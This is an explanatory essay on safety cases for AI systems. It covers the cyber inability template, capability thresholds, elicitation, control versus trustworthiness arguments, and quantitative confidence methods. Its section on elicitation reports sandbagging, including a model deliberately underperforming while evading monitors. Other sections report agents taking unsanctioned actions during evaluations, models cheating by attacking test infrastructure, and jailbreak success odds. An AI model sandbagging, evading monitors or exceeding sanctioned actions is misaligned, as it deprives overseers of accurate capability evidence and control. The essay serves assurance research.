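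A hospital that uses a language model only to summarise patients' notes can narrow the domain considerably. It can say who will read the summaries, list what might go wrong and test for it, and perhaps show that an existing standard for medical software fits the application. But it may have no control over the model, and if the supplier changes the model, the hospital's test results will apply to a version no longer in use.

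Companies that develop the most capable models have mostly judged safety by what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone carry out a biological attack. Habli and colleagues accept that some capabilities are worrying in any application. But evidence that a model cannot help with such an attack does not show that its summaries of patients' notes are safe to rely on.

### Extending the established norms

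Habli and colleagues, at the University of York, argue that traditional safety norms "remain relevant" to AI and that its complexity makes rigour more necessary. These norms include deriving safety requirements from hazards, judging safety in context, and matching the effort to the risk.

The sepsis system is one of the better pieces of evidence that ordinary hazard analysis can find a serious problem in a learned system and greatly reduce it. Its developers started from a clinical hazard, sudden changes of dose, and retrained the model with information about the relative change in dose and a penalty for large changes. After retraining, it recommended such changes in 8% of cases instead of 35%. That was still more than double the clinicians' 3%, and the evaluation used past cases, so it does not show how patients treated on the system's advice would fare.

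Older engineering methods can also limit the damage a learned component does. In another of their examples, a monitor checks the output of an AI component that stabilises a drone and blocks unexpectedly large changes of direction. The AI component then needs less assurance. A monitor is harder to build for an image classifier, because during operation there is usually no independent record of what is in the picture.

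John McDermid is an author of both *Closing the gaps* and *The BIG Argument*, and the two papers can be reconciled. Engineers can still expect requirements to come from hazards while accepting that ISO 26262 does not cover every hazard of a driverless car. Habli and colleagues write that handing critical tasks from people to AI "fundamentally challenges" long-established engineering standards. They expect a more detailed argument the more critical, novel and uncertain a system is, so they too would ask for more than a certificate of compliance.

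A more serious disagreement is about how far the old methods can be extended. If Bloomfield and Rushby are right that classical assurance needs near-complete understanding of critical components, then more data checks and tests on a model may never justify the confidence that its use requires. The safety argument would then have to depend on simpler parts around the model, such as the drone's monitor. For a general-purpose model, Habli and colleagues propose showing with high confidence that it lacks behaviours such as undermining human oversight, then assessing the safety risk once someone has decided where it will be used. They acknowledged in 2025 that research on safety arguments for these models was at an early stage and had not yet received independent scrutiny.

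## Which further claims have to be shown, and with what evidence?

Suppose a supplier tells a hospital that its software for summarising patients' notes meets a published standard and is therefore safe. The "therefore" depends on six claims besides compliance itself:

| Claim | Question it answers | Evidence that could support it | Typical defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Does the software meet the standard's requirements? | Test reports and an audit of the project's records | The auditor examined an earlier version |
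| Applicability | Does the standard fit this kind of system, hazard and use? | A comparison of the standard's scope with the hospital's plans | The standard assumes that developers can specify the software's behaviour in full |
| Efficacy | Does meeting the standard make systems safer? | Accident or defect records for compliant and non-compliant products, or experiments | Careful companies comply and also make safer products, so the standard may add nothing |
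| Coverage of the remaining hazards | What could go wrong that the standard does not address? | A hazard analysis of the software on the ward, with a control for each hazard | Nobody considered that doctors might stop reading the full notes |
| Validity of the measurements | Do the tests measure what matters? | A comparison of test scores with errors on the ward | The test notes are tidier than real ones |
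| Competence and independence of the assessors | Could the assessors have found a serious fault, and were they free to report it? | Accreditation, their record of finding faults, the terms of their contract | The supplier chose the assessors and decides what they may publish |
| Continued validity after changes | Does the argument still describe the system in use? | Version records, monitoring, new tests after each change | The supplier replaced the underlying model last week |

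None of the sources for this list sets out all seven claims. The claims about compliance, applicability and efficacy come from research on software standards, and the claim about remaining hazards follows from HSE's treatment of good practice as a minimum. The claim about measurements comes mainly from Goemans and colleagues. The claim about assessors draws on European rail law, which requires assessment bodies to be accredited or recognised.

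The claim that a safety case remains valid over time comes from work on AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises safety cases for frontier models because their authors rarely treat them as a tool for managing risk throughout a system's life. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose that approval last for a fixed period, after which the regulator would reassess the system. They also want auditors to keep checking in the meantime and to revoke the certificate if new evidence invalidates the argument.

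The hospital does not have to collect all this evidence itself. A regulator could study whether the standard works, so that each user does not have to. The remaining hazards depend on who reads the summaries and what they do next, which only the hospital can find out.

Primary evidence is about the system itself, and secondary evidence is about how far to trust other evidence. A test score for the summariser is primary evidence, while a check that the test's reference answers were correct is secondary. The claims about measurements and assessors rest mostly on secondary evidence, which developers can easily leave out because a good score looks complete without it.

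It can be hard to find assessors who are both competent and independent. The supplier's engineers know the software best, but they have the most to lose from a bad result. Outsiders may get too little time or access, but they can find flaws the developer missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that a US government team found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computers the agent had access to. Clymer and colleagues also propose that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside the safety case, so that somebody has the job of arguing that the system is dangerous.

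### One path through the cyber inability template

The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues works out many of these claims for a frontier model. The Centre for the Governance of AI wrote it with the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models and is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* explains that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a model is safe is implicitly making an inability argument. The template makes the argument explicit, so that critics can see which step to dispute.

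The table follows one path from the top claim to a test result. The codes come from the template. Each row pairs a main claim with the adequacy claim needed for the next claim down to support it.

| Main claim | Adequacy claim beside it |
|---|---|
| The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk (C1.1) | The developer has chosen the right risk models to check (C3.x) |
| The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to a higher level of skill at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure (C3.1) | The proxy tasks stand in well for that ability (C5.1), and the pass mark separates harmless scores from dangerous ones (C5.2) |
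| The model performs below the threshold on the proxy tasks (C4.1, C4.2) | The ways of running the test cover the ways an attacker would use the model (C6.x) |
| In a particular test, the model scored below the threshold (C7.1) | The evaluators drew out the model's full ability (C7.x): they tried hard enough (C8.1), and the model did not hold back on purpose (C8.2) |

Goemans and colleagues left the meaning of "unacceptable" to judgement. They thought nobody could reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold for frontier AI, and that attaching test scores to such a threshold would suggest more rigour than existed. Someone outside the safety case decides how much risk is acceptable, after weighing the model's benefits.

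The template divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones. Developers may not be able to foresee a novel attack, so they cannot test for it beforehand. The template instead relies on monitoring after release, with procedures for revising the safety case and for taking the model offline. However, harm could occur before monitoring detects it, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to shut down its product. If anyone can download the model's files, the company may also be unable to take the model offline.

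For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. The attacker in the worked example is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst with little knowledge of security, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks. The method is finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and the target is critical national infrastructure, such as the energy or water supply. The AI model would fail the test if it let this person perform at least as well as a cybersecurity apprentice with one to three years of professional experience.

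Developers need to check only the "easiest" risk models, on the reasoning that a model that cannot help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one. This assumes that the same things are difficult for models and people. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of an OpenAI model published in 2026, gives some reason to doubt that. It graded challenges from Easy to Elite. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved an Elite challenge, so the grades did separate the hardest challenges from the rest. Below that level, though, failure on one grade was a poor guide to failure on the next.

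Another defeater for the choice of risk models is that governments keep some methods of attack secret, so developers may need help from a national cybersecurity agency to know which attacks to consider.

### Proxy tasks

Evaluators can't test a model by having a data analyst use it to attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks. In the template, these are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a "flag", usually a random string of characters hidden in a computer system. A program can score the result because the model either finds the string or doesn't. The template has one set of exercises for discovering vulnerabilities and another for exploiting them. In a discovery task, the model might have to identify which file contains a flaw, and then which lines of code.

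The task adequacy claim (C5.1) is that failing these exercises is a good sign that the model could not help with the real attack. That could be true because the exercises involve the same steps as the attack, or because scores on them predict success at it for some other reason. Goemans and colleagues would support the claim with experiments and expert judgement. They name two defeaters. Evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks the model does badly on, and separate scores may miss what a model can do when it combines several skills.

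A proxy task can also overstate or understate a model's ability, and only understating it endangers an inability argument. AISI runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. In July 2026, AISI noted that its ranges lacked the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected organisation. A model might therefore succeed on a range and fail against a real company. This does little harm to an inability argument, because a model that fails against an undefended network will probably fail against a defended one too. A proxy understates ability when the model fails the task for an irrelevant reason, such as an awkward file format, but could have carried out the attack.

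### Thresholds

The claim of threshold adequacy (C5.2) is that the pass mark corresponds to a real difference in what an attacker could do. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how non-experts and apprentices score on the same exercises with only internet search. The best way to find out is to run an experiment, but volunteers may be less determined than criminals.

The evidence behind thresholds for biological risk can vary a lot. *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety report that OpenAI published with the model in September 2026, describes a set of questions about virology experiments that 36 virologists had also answered. The expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, so OpenAI took 31% as its estimate for the 80th percentile and used that as the threshold. For three newer tests of more advanced biological design, OpenAI based the thresholds on internal discussion and a survey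 of 14 outside experts, and in one case also on a statistical baseline. OpenAI acknowledges that setting these thresholds is difficult.

The virology threshold has firmer support, since it comes from people's actual scores. But someone still has to show that a model with an expert's score would help a novice as much as an expert would, because guiding a novice through an experiment involves more than answering questions about a failed one.

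### Elicitation

A low score supports an inability argument only if the evaluators got the model to perform at its best, which researchers call elicitation. Goemans and colleagues divide elicitation failures into two kinds.

Prosaic under-elicitation (C8.1) is a lack of effort or skill by the evaluators. A model may do much better with a web browser, a carefully written prompt or software that lets it work through a task in many steps. It may also improve after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. Under the template, evaluators should keep refining these aids on practice tasks until the model stops failing for spurious reasons and more effort brings little improvement. How much effort is enough depends on the attacker in the risk model. A nation state, for example, may have a private collection of software flaws to train a model on, which no evaluator can reproduce.

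Refusals can hide ability too. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal on a test counts as a wrong answer unless somebody corrects for it. OpenAI's system card includes a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge with a threshold of 80%. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%, or 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. Astra would probably have answered some of the refused questions wrongly, so its true ability lies between the two figures. A reviewer who saw only the lower score might accept an inability argument without knowing that Astra could be above the threshold.

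AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual limits on how much computation a model may use during a test also changed its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it could solve. A report that a model failed a test is therefore incomplete unless it states the limit used.

The other failure is sandbagging (C8.2), in which a model deliberately performs worse than it could. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. Their main safeguard is fine-tuning, because they expect it to be hard for a model to keep hiding an ability when it is being trained to use it. They acknowledge that fine-tuning could fail, for example if the training examples are poorly suited to the model.

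By September 2026, OpenAI researchers had found that when they pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade their monitors, it could sandbag, or deliberately underperform on evaluations, without being caught. Because they prompted this behaviour, the result does not show that Astra sandbags of its own accord. But it does weaken the support for C8.2 that an evaluator gets from reading the model's written reasoning and finding nothing suspicious.

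### Three standards inside the template

Goemans and colleagues suggest citing a standard or guidelines in three places, each time to support an adequacy claim. Each citation needs its own backing.

They suggest outside validation or adherence to a task standard to address the worry that evaluators choose convenient tasks. They cite a standard from METR, a nonprofit research group that measures what AI models can do. It is meant to make evaluation tasks portable, which would let a sceptic run the same tasks and check the score. But a trivial puzzle can be just as portable as a realistic one, so complying with the standard doesn't provide the evidence needed for C5.1 or C5.2. Supporting C5.1 requires evidence that scores on these tasks predict success against real infrastructure, and supporting C5.2 requires scores from people at each level of skill.

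The template cites METR's guidelines on elicitation to show that the evaluators tried hard enough. The efficacy claim is that evaluators who follow the guidelines get close to the best score anyone could get. This can be tested directly by giving the same model to a second team with a larger budget and permission to ignore the guidelines. If the second team gets a much higher score, following the guidelines was not good evidence of full elicitation. The test would need to be repeated as tools improve, because guidelines written for 2024 models may recommend too small a budget for later ones.

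The third citation is to audits against ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Goemans and colleagues call such audits indirect evidence. As with other management standards, the audit covers the organisation as a whole, so an auditor could correctly confirm that the company reviews all its evaluations even if the evaluators used a poor prompt and nobody noticed. Backing for the audit would include evidence that the auditor examined the evaluation team's work, and that certified companies elicit more from their models than uncertified ones do.

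All three can still help a reviewer. Shared tasks make cheating harder, guidelines prevent some basic mistakes, and an audit may reveal that nobody was responsible for checking the results. The template also calls for independent review of the evaluators' report and of the transcripts of individual runs. These reviews are better evidence, because a reviewer can see in a transcript whether the model failed at the hacking or at something else.

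### What happened to the inability argument in 2026

The template's lowest dangerous score is that of a cybersecurity apprentice. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models' success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. This makes it hard to argue that a model can't help a data analyst perform at an apprentice's level, though it doesn't prove that it can.

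In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The model failed, but AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. On AISI's ranges generally, the model's performance was still rising when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write.

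The warning was justified. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by mid-May, Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. It had also completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in six of ten. Any safety case that cited the April failure as evidence that the model lacked the capability would have been out of date within weeks.

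AISI also measures how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. At the February rate, a developer whose model can complete tasks a quarter as long as the dangerous ones should expect a successor to reach them in under ten months. An inability argument for one model is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if the current model seems to fall well short of the dangerous tasks.

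OpenAI gave up the argument for its own most capable model that summer. Its company safety framework defines a Critical level of cyber capability, which a model reaches if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

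On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Because the burden of proof is on the developer, an inability argument fails at that point, even if no one has proved that the model is dangerous.

On 1 September the company concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Its evaluators worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so they built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened web browser and took control of the computer. The second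 test is a good example of secondary evidence, because it checked whether the first score could be trusted.

The strongest public result came in December 2026, from a range that AISI calls Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with much stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

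Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes serious limitations in the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and an important Windows protection was disabled. A mistake in the setup gave the models more access than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

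A developer making an inability argument could no longer claim that such attacks cost too much for someone with a small budget. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, well within the $1,000 that the template gives its technical non-expert. This doesn't show that a data analyst could have carried out the attack, since AISI's specialists set up the test and did not measure how much the model would help a human attacker.

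Zero Energy also weakens the template's division between conventional and novel attacks. The models did their own security research and devised new techniques when they got stuck. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues could treat AI-enabled novel attacks as speculative and leave them to monitoring after release, but a developer with a model like Astra has to consider them before release.

Inability arguments are still useful. AISI had always limited its template to systems with low enough capabilities, and expected confidence in the argument to fall as scores approached the thresholds. Many smaller models are presumably still far below those thresholds. OpenAI also still relied on inability for Astra in other areas. It judged that Astra had not reached the Critical level in biology because the model stayed below the threshold on all four relevant tests. This argument depends on the same kinds of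 adequacy claim as the cyber template, including claims about thresholds that rest partly on the survey of 14 experts.

### Why safeguards and reliable behaviour need more support

According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report, OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy result by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter protection against misuse. This may be true, but it is a different argument, namely that safeguards will prevent a harm the model may be capable of.

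Clymer and colleagues distinguish several such arguments. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards prevent the model from causing a catastrophe, even if the model or its users try to cause one. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model will not cause a catastrophe because it reliably behaves as intended. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move from inability arguments to control arguments, and then to trustworthiness arguments, as models become more powerful.

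An inability argument, if it is sound, holds in any realistic setting. A thief who copied the model and ran it without any monitoring would still be unable to cause the harm. A control argument holds only while the safeguards are in place, so the developer has to support several claims that an inability argument can do without:

- The safeguards cover every route to the model, including use inside the company and theft of its files.
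- Attackers cannot get around them with the time and skill they have.
- The safeguards keep running throughout the period of use, and somebody responds to alarms quickly enough.
- The model will not defeat the safeguards itself.

The claims about attackers and about the model are both inability claims, so they have the same problems as the template. Testers have to choose attacks that represent real ones, decide how much resistance is enough, and show that they tried as hard as a determined attacker would. A safeguards argument therefore includes inability arguments as well as further claims.

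The figures for Astra show why resistance is hard to establish. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other layers of protection, including automatic classifiers that look for misuse. The developer would therefore need evidence of how well all the layers together resist repeated attacks. According to the British government's report from December 2025, AISI's testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they had tested, though the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had increased from minutes to several hours.

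OpenAI also has to guard against Astra taking harmful action that nobody asked for, both after release and during development, including testing. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A safety case that covers only customers' use of a model would not cover such an incident.

A control argument is harder still for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove its refusals and run it without monitoring. The developer of such a model therefore relies mainly on an inability argument. In July 2026, AISI found that leading downloadable models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The National Cyber Security Centre expects downloadable models to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027. Their developers may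 then be unable to make an inability argument and have no safeguards to rely on instead.

Trustworthiness arguments need evidence about what a model will do in untested situations. Clymer and colleagues name two main difficulties. Conditions after release may differ from test conditions, for instance because millions of users put more effort into finding jailbreaks than the evaluators did. Some inputs that lead to disaster may also be so rare that they never come up in testing.

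The second difficulty is partly that a test can be too small to catch rare failures. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. That is useful evidence about common misbehaviour. But if a model did something catastrophic once in every million tasks, a test of 54,000 would have only about a 5% chance of including at least one case.

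Results can also depend heavily on the situation the testers choose. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Later in September, AISI found in its own simulations that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Both findings can be correct, and OpenAI had by then already revised its system card to explain that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

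## How does doubt about the evidence change the conclusion?

Suppose the conclusion of a safety case needs four claims, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, so that learning one is false reveals nothing about the others, the probability that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If nobody knows how the claims depend on one another, the reviewer can add the four 5% doubts to get 20%, so confidence in the conclusion is at least 80%. It falls that low only if no two of the claims can be false together. If the claims can only be false together, for example because of a single shared mistake, confidence in the conclusion is 95%.

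Barrett and colleagues call these calculations the product method and the sum of doubts. Both belong to a method for building and judging safety cases that Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) and have since extended. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both, but the sum of doubts is a valid lower bound without it.

These percentages express confidence in an argument, not the probability of an accident. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to trust in a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and has been right 19 times out of 20. The claim is that tomorrow will be sunny, and the 95% is how far to trust it. A safety claim can also contain a probability, and a developer may gain confidence by making a weaker claim. For example, "The model poses no cyber risk" is very hard to support, but it may be easier to support a claim that the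 chance of losses above a stated sum is below a stated limit.

### Seven claims about taking a model offline

Barrett and colleagues tried both calculations on their invented example of a developer that would need at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline. For illustration, they assumed 60% confidence that monitoring detects every such attack within a day, 90% that staff revise the safety case within five days, and 80% that the model goes offline within one more day. Multiplying these gives 43%.

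The argument also needs four side-claims, including the one that rules out delays between the steps. With these included, the product method gave a confidence of only about 20%. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the sum-of-doubts method gave a lower bound of zero on confidence.

A developer who left out the side-claims could have reported 43% instead of 20% with exactly the same staff and procedures. A committee might delay the shutdown whether or not anyone had written that possibility down. A longer chain of claims therefore exposes doubt that was already there. A short argument that ends in compliance with a standard can also hide doubt. If a reviewer gives "compliant, therefore safe" 95%, that figure has to account for any doubt about whether the standard fits the system, whether the standard works and whether the tests were sound.

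The calculation can also be unfair to a careful developer, because every extra claim with any doubt lowers the figure, even if the developer added it to justify a step more thoroughly. Bloomfield and Rushby allow an assessor to raise the figure to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are ad hoc and subjective. Comparing two developers' figures would be unwise unless they had broken down their arguments in similar detail.

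To reach 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts. That claim is a small fragment of a safety case. If a whole case had 50 such parts, each would need about 99.9%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims about the future, such as whether executives would really shut down a profitable model.

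They mention that a developer can instead justify a probability indirectly, by showing that it followed a standard that defines the probability. This shortens the calculation but leaves the same doubts about the standard.

A better way to raise confidence is to find a second argument for the same claim. If either of two arguments would establish the claim, each has an 80% chance of being sound, and they fail independently, there is a 96% chance that at least one is sound. Barrett and colleagues suggest looking for sub-claims that rely on different mechanisms. Two evaluations that share a faulty scoring program would provide much less than 96% confidence.

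### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A pass rate of 90% might come from 10 tests or from 1,000, and a single percentage hides the difference. Subjective logic, a method of reasoning with uncertain beliefs, replaces the percentage with three numbers that add up to one. Belief is the support for a claim, disbelief is the support for its opposite, and uncertainty is whatever the evidence leaves open. With *r* successes and *s* failures, the usual formulas are:

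belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The 2 in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before testing starts. To get a single best estimate, the assessor normally counts half the uncertainty as success. Nine passes in 10 tests give a belief of 75%, a disbelief of 8% and an uncertainty of 17%, so the best estimate is 83%. With 900 passes in 1,000 tests, the uncertainty is only 0.2% and the best estimate is 89.9%.

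Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, use this to combine primary and secondary evidence. They begin with an opinion about the system, such as its test score, and then "discount" it by an opinion about how far to trust the score. They multiply both the belief and the disbelief in the original opinion by *t*, the belief that the score is trustworthy, and assign the rest to uncertainty. Reducing both is reasonable for wrong labels, because if the label on a test image is wrong, the assessor doesn't know whether the model really passed or failed on that image.

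Herd and Burton trained a neural network to recognise traffic signs, for a car that must hand control back to the driver at construction sites. It recognised 470 of the 480 construction signs in the test, a recall of 98%. Allowing for the small number of signs, they put the 95% interval at 95.6% to 99.1%. When they also discounted the score for the network's calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matched how often it was right, the lower end fell to 94%.

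Gaps in the test data could matter much more. Herd and Burton kept the network and its test score the same but varied the share of road conditions, such as combinations of rain, darkness and snow, that the images covered. The lower end of the interval fell from 91% with 99% coverage to 70% with 90% coverage.

### How 99.5% becomes 98.76%

Burton and others applied the method to a larger test in 2026. A classifier passed 39,800 of 40,000 tests, a recall of 99.5%. Of 1,000 labels sampled and checked, 997 were correct. The supplier claimed that the data was 99.5% representative of real use but gave no evidence for this.

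| Opinion about | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, from 40,000 tests | 99.495% | 0.500% | 0.005% |
| Labels, from 1,000 checks | 99.50% | 0.30% | 0.20% |
| Representativeness, from the supplier | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Recall after both discounts | 98.01% | 0.49% | 1.50% |

Counting half of the final uncertainty as success gives 98.01% + 0.75% = 98.76%, the adjusted estimate in the example. The calculation reproduces that figure if the supplier's 99.5% means a belief of 99% plus half of a 1% uncertainty. If 99.5% were the belief alone, the adjusted estimate would be 99.0%.

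A plain product of the three rates, 0.995 × 0.997 × 0.995, gives about 98.7%, which is close to the subjective logic result. The product counts every wrong label and every unrepresentative image as a classifier failure, whereas subjective logic counts them as unknown and then counts half of the unknown cases as successes. The subjective logic calculation also starts from a lower belief in representativeness, 99% instead of 99.5%, which offsets most of the difference.

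The range of plausible values changes more than the best estimate. The lower end of a 95% interval for recall is about 99.4% from the 40,000 tests alone, but about 96.3% after the discounts. If the target were 98%, the classifier would meet it on the best estimate but miss it on the lower bound. The final uncertainty is as large as if the developer had run only about 131 tests, so running another 40,000 on the same data would barely help.

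Most of this uncertainty comes from the supplier's unsupported assertion. A more sceptical reviewer might assign it 90% belief and leave the other 10% uncertain. The best estimate would then be 94.3%, and the lower end of the interval about 81%.

The supplier's number looks as reliable in the table as the figures for the labels and the test results, but only those figures come from counts that somebody could repeat. The method makes no distinction between them. The developer could replace the supplier's number with evidence, for instance by comparing the mix of weather, lighting and locations in the test set with a record of where the system will operate.

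Subjective logic also has rules for evidence that strengthens a claim. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) describes one called cumulative fusion, which reduces uncertainty by combining separate evidence for the same claim. The sources of evidence must not overlap. If two teams each run 500 tests on different images, fusion can treat them as 1,000 tests, but if the teams use the same images, it would count the evidence twice. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses fusion in a method for revising confidence while a system is operating.

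### How far testing alone can go

For rare events such as collisions, the amount of testing becomes a problem even if all the test data are perfect. Burton and others consider a target of 3.85 million km, on average, between collisions. Suppose collisions happen independently and at a constant rate. If the true average distance between them is *m*, the probability of driving a distance *d* without one is:

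e^(−*d*/*m*)

To be 95% confident that a car meets the target, a manufacturer has to drive it without a collision for a distance *d* that a car only just meeting the target would have at most a 5% chance of completing collision-free. Setting e^(−*d*/*m*) equal to 0.05 gives *d* = *m* × ln 20, or about three times *m*. For the target of *m* = 3.85 million km, *d* is 11.5 million km, while Burton and others give 11.6 million.

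A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 500 km a day, would need nearly eight months to cover that distance. One collision during that time would raise the required distance to about 18.3 million km. If the manufacturer changed the driving software halfway through, it would have to justify counting any of the kilometres driven with the earlier version.

A target ten times as strict needs ten times as much driving. This is the main reason developers of very safe systems also need other evidence, such as an analysis of the design. Such evidence exists for aircraft software before its first flight, but is much harder to produce for a learned system.

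### How much does a piece of evidence weigh?

A reviewer may be very confident in a claim and still have learned almost nothing from the evidence for it. If people already thought a model was harmless, they will probably still think so after a badly designed test. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask whether the evidence can discriminate between the claim and its opposite. Philosophers call formulas for this confirmation measures, and the idea dates back to wartime codebreaking by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. A popular one, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is:

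(*P*(*e* | *c*) − *P*(*e* | not *c*)) / (*P*(*e* | *c*) + *P*(*e* | not *c*))

Here *P*(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *P*(*e* | not *c*) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

Suppose the claim is that a model can't help with a cyberattack, and the evidence is that it failed a hacking test. Say a harmless model would fail 95% of the time. If the evaluators made little effort to draw out the model's abilities, a dangerous model might fail 60% of the time. The measure is then (0.95 − 0.60) / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 0.23. If they tried hard enough that a dangerous model would fail only 5% of the time, the measure rises to 0.90.

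A reviewer who was 90% confident before the test would be about 93% confident after the careless version and 99% after the careful one. The careless version adds only about three percentage points to the confidence the reviewer already had. Similarly, if almost every applicant gets a certificate, including those with unsafe products, the certificate is very weak evidence that a product is safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, the means of deciding whether each test result is correct. Engineers had validated the oracle thoroughly against the previous version of the system, but the requirements had since changed slightly, and the old validation gave no evidence of how the oracle handles the changed requirements. Without more information about the changes, Bloomfield and Rushby put the measure at zero.

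In most cases they advise using ratings such as low, medium and high in the formula instead of numbers. The formula's main use is then to make reviewers think about how the same evidence could have appeared if the claim were false.

Barrett and colleagues applied these ideas to the claim that monitoring would detect every novel cyberattack within a day. They imagined two kinds of monitoring: automated analysis of criminal chat groups on the dark web, and threat reports shared by companies' security teams. The second source adds little unless it detects attacks that the first misses. Estimating the overlap would take expert judgement, and Barrett and colleagues did not calculate a value.

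Barrett and colleagues also had a serious doubt about the evidence, because attackers try to avoid detection and sometimes exploit a flaw for a long time before anyone notices. If the developer could neither remove nor reduce that doubt, the safety case would fail. To continue the exercise, they assumed that only a minor doubt remained, about how quickly monitoring would detect an attack. Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment even for a minor doubt, but it is unclear how anyone could assess the harm from an attack that nobody has yet imagined.

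Bloomfield and Rushby do not specify how high a confirmation measure must be for a claim to be accepted. Barrett and colleagues presume this is because the answer depends on the system and the stakes. That is reasonable, but a developer and a regulator could then agree on every probability in the formula and still disagree about whether the evidence was sufficient. If the developer chooses the threshold after seeing the result, the measure provides little protection against wishful thinking.

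### Has anyone validated the numbers?

Graydon and Holloway, who questioned the record of software standards, raised a similar objection to methods for quantifying confidence. Barrett and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway found that proponents usually illustrate these methods with examples rather than test them in controlled experiments or against historical cases. Some of the methods could also produce implausible results. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods "require further validation" before they are recommended for decisions about critical systems.

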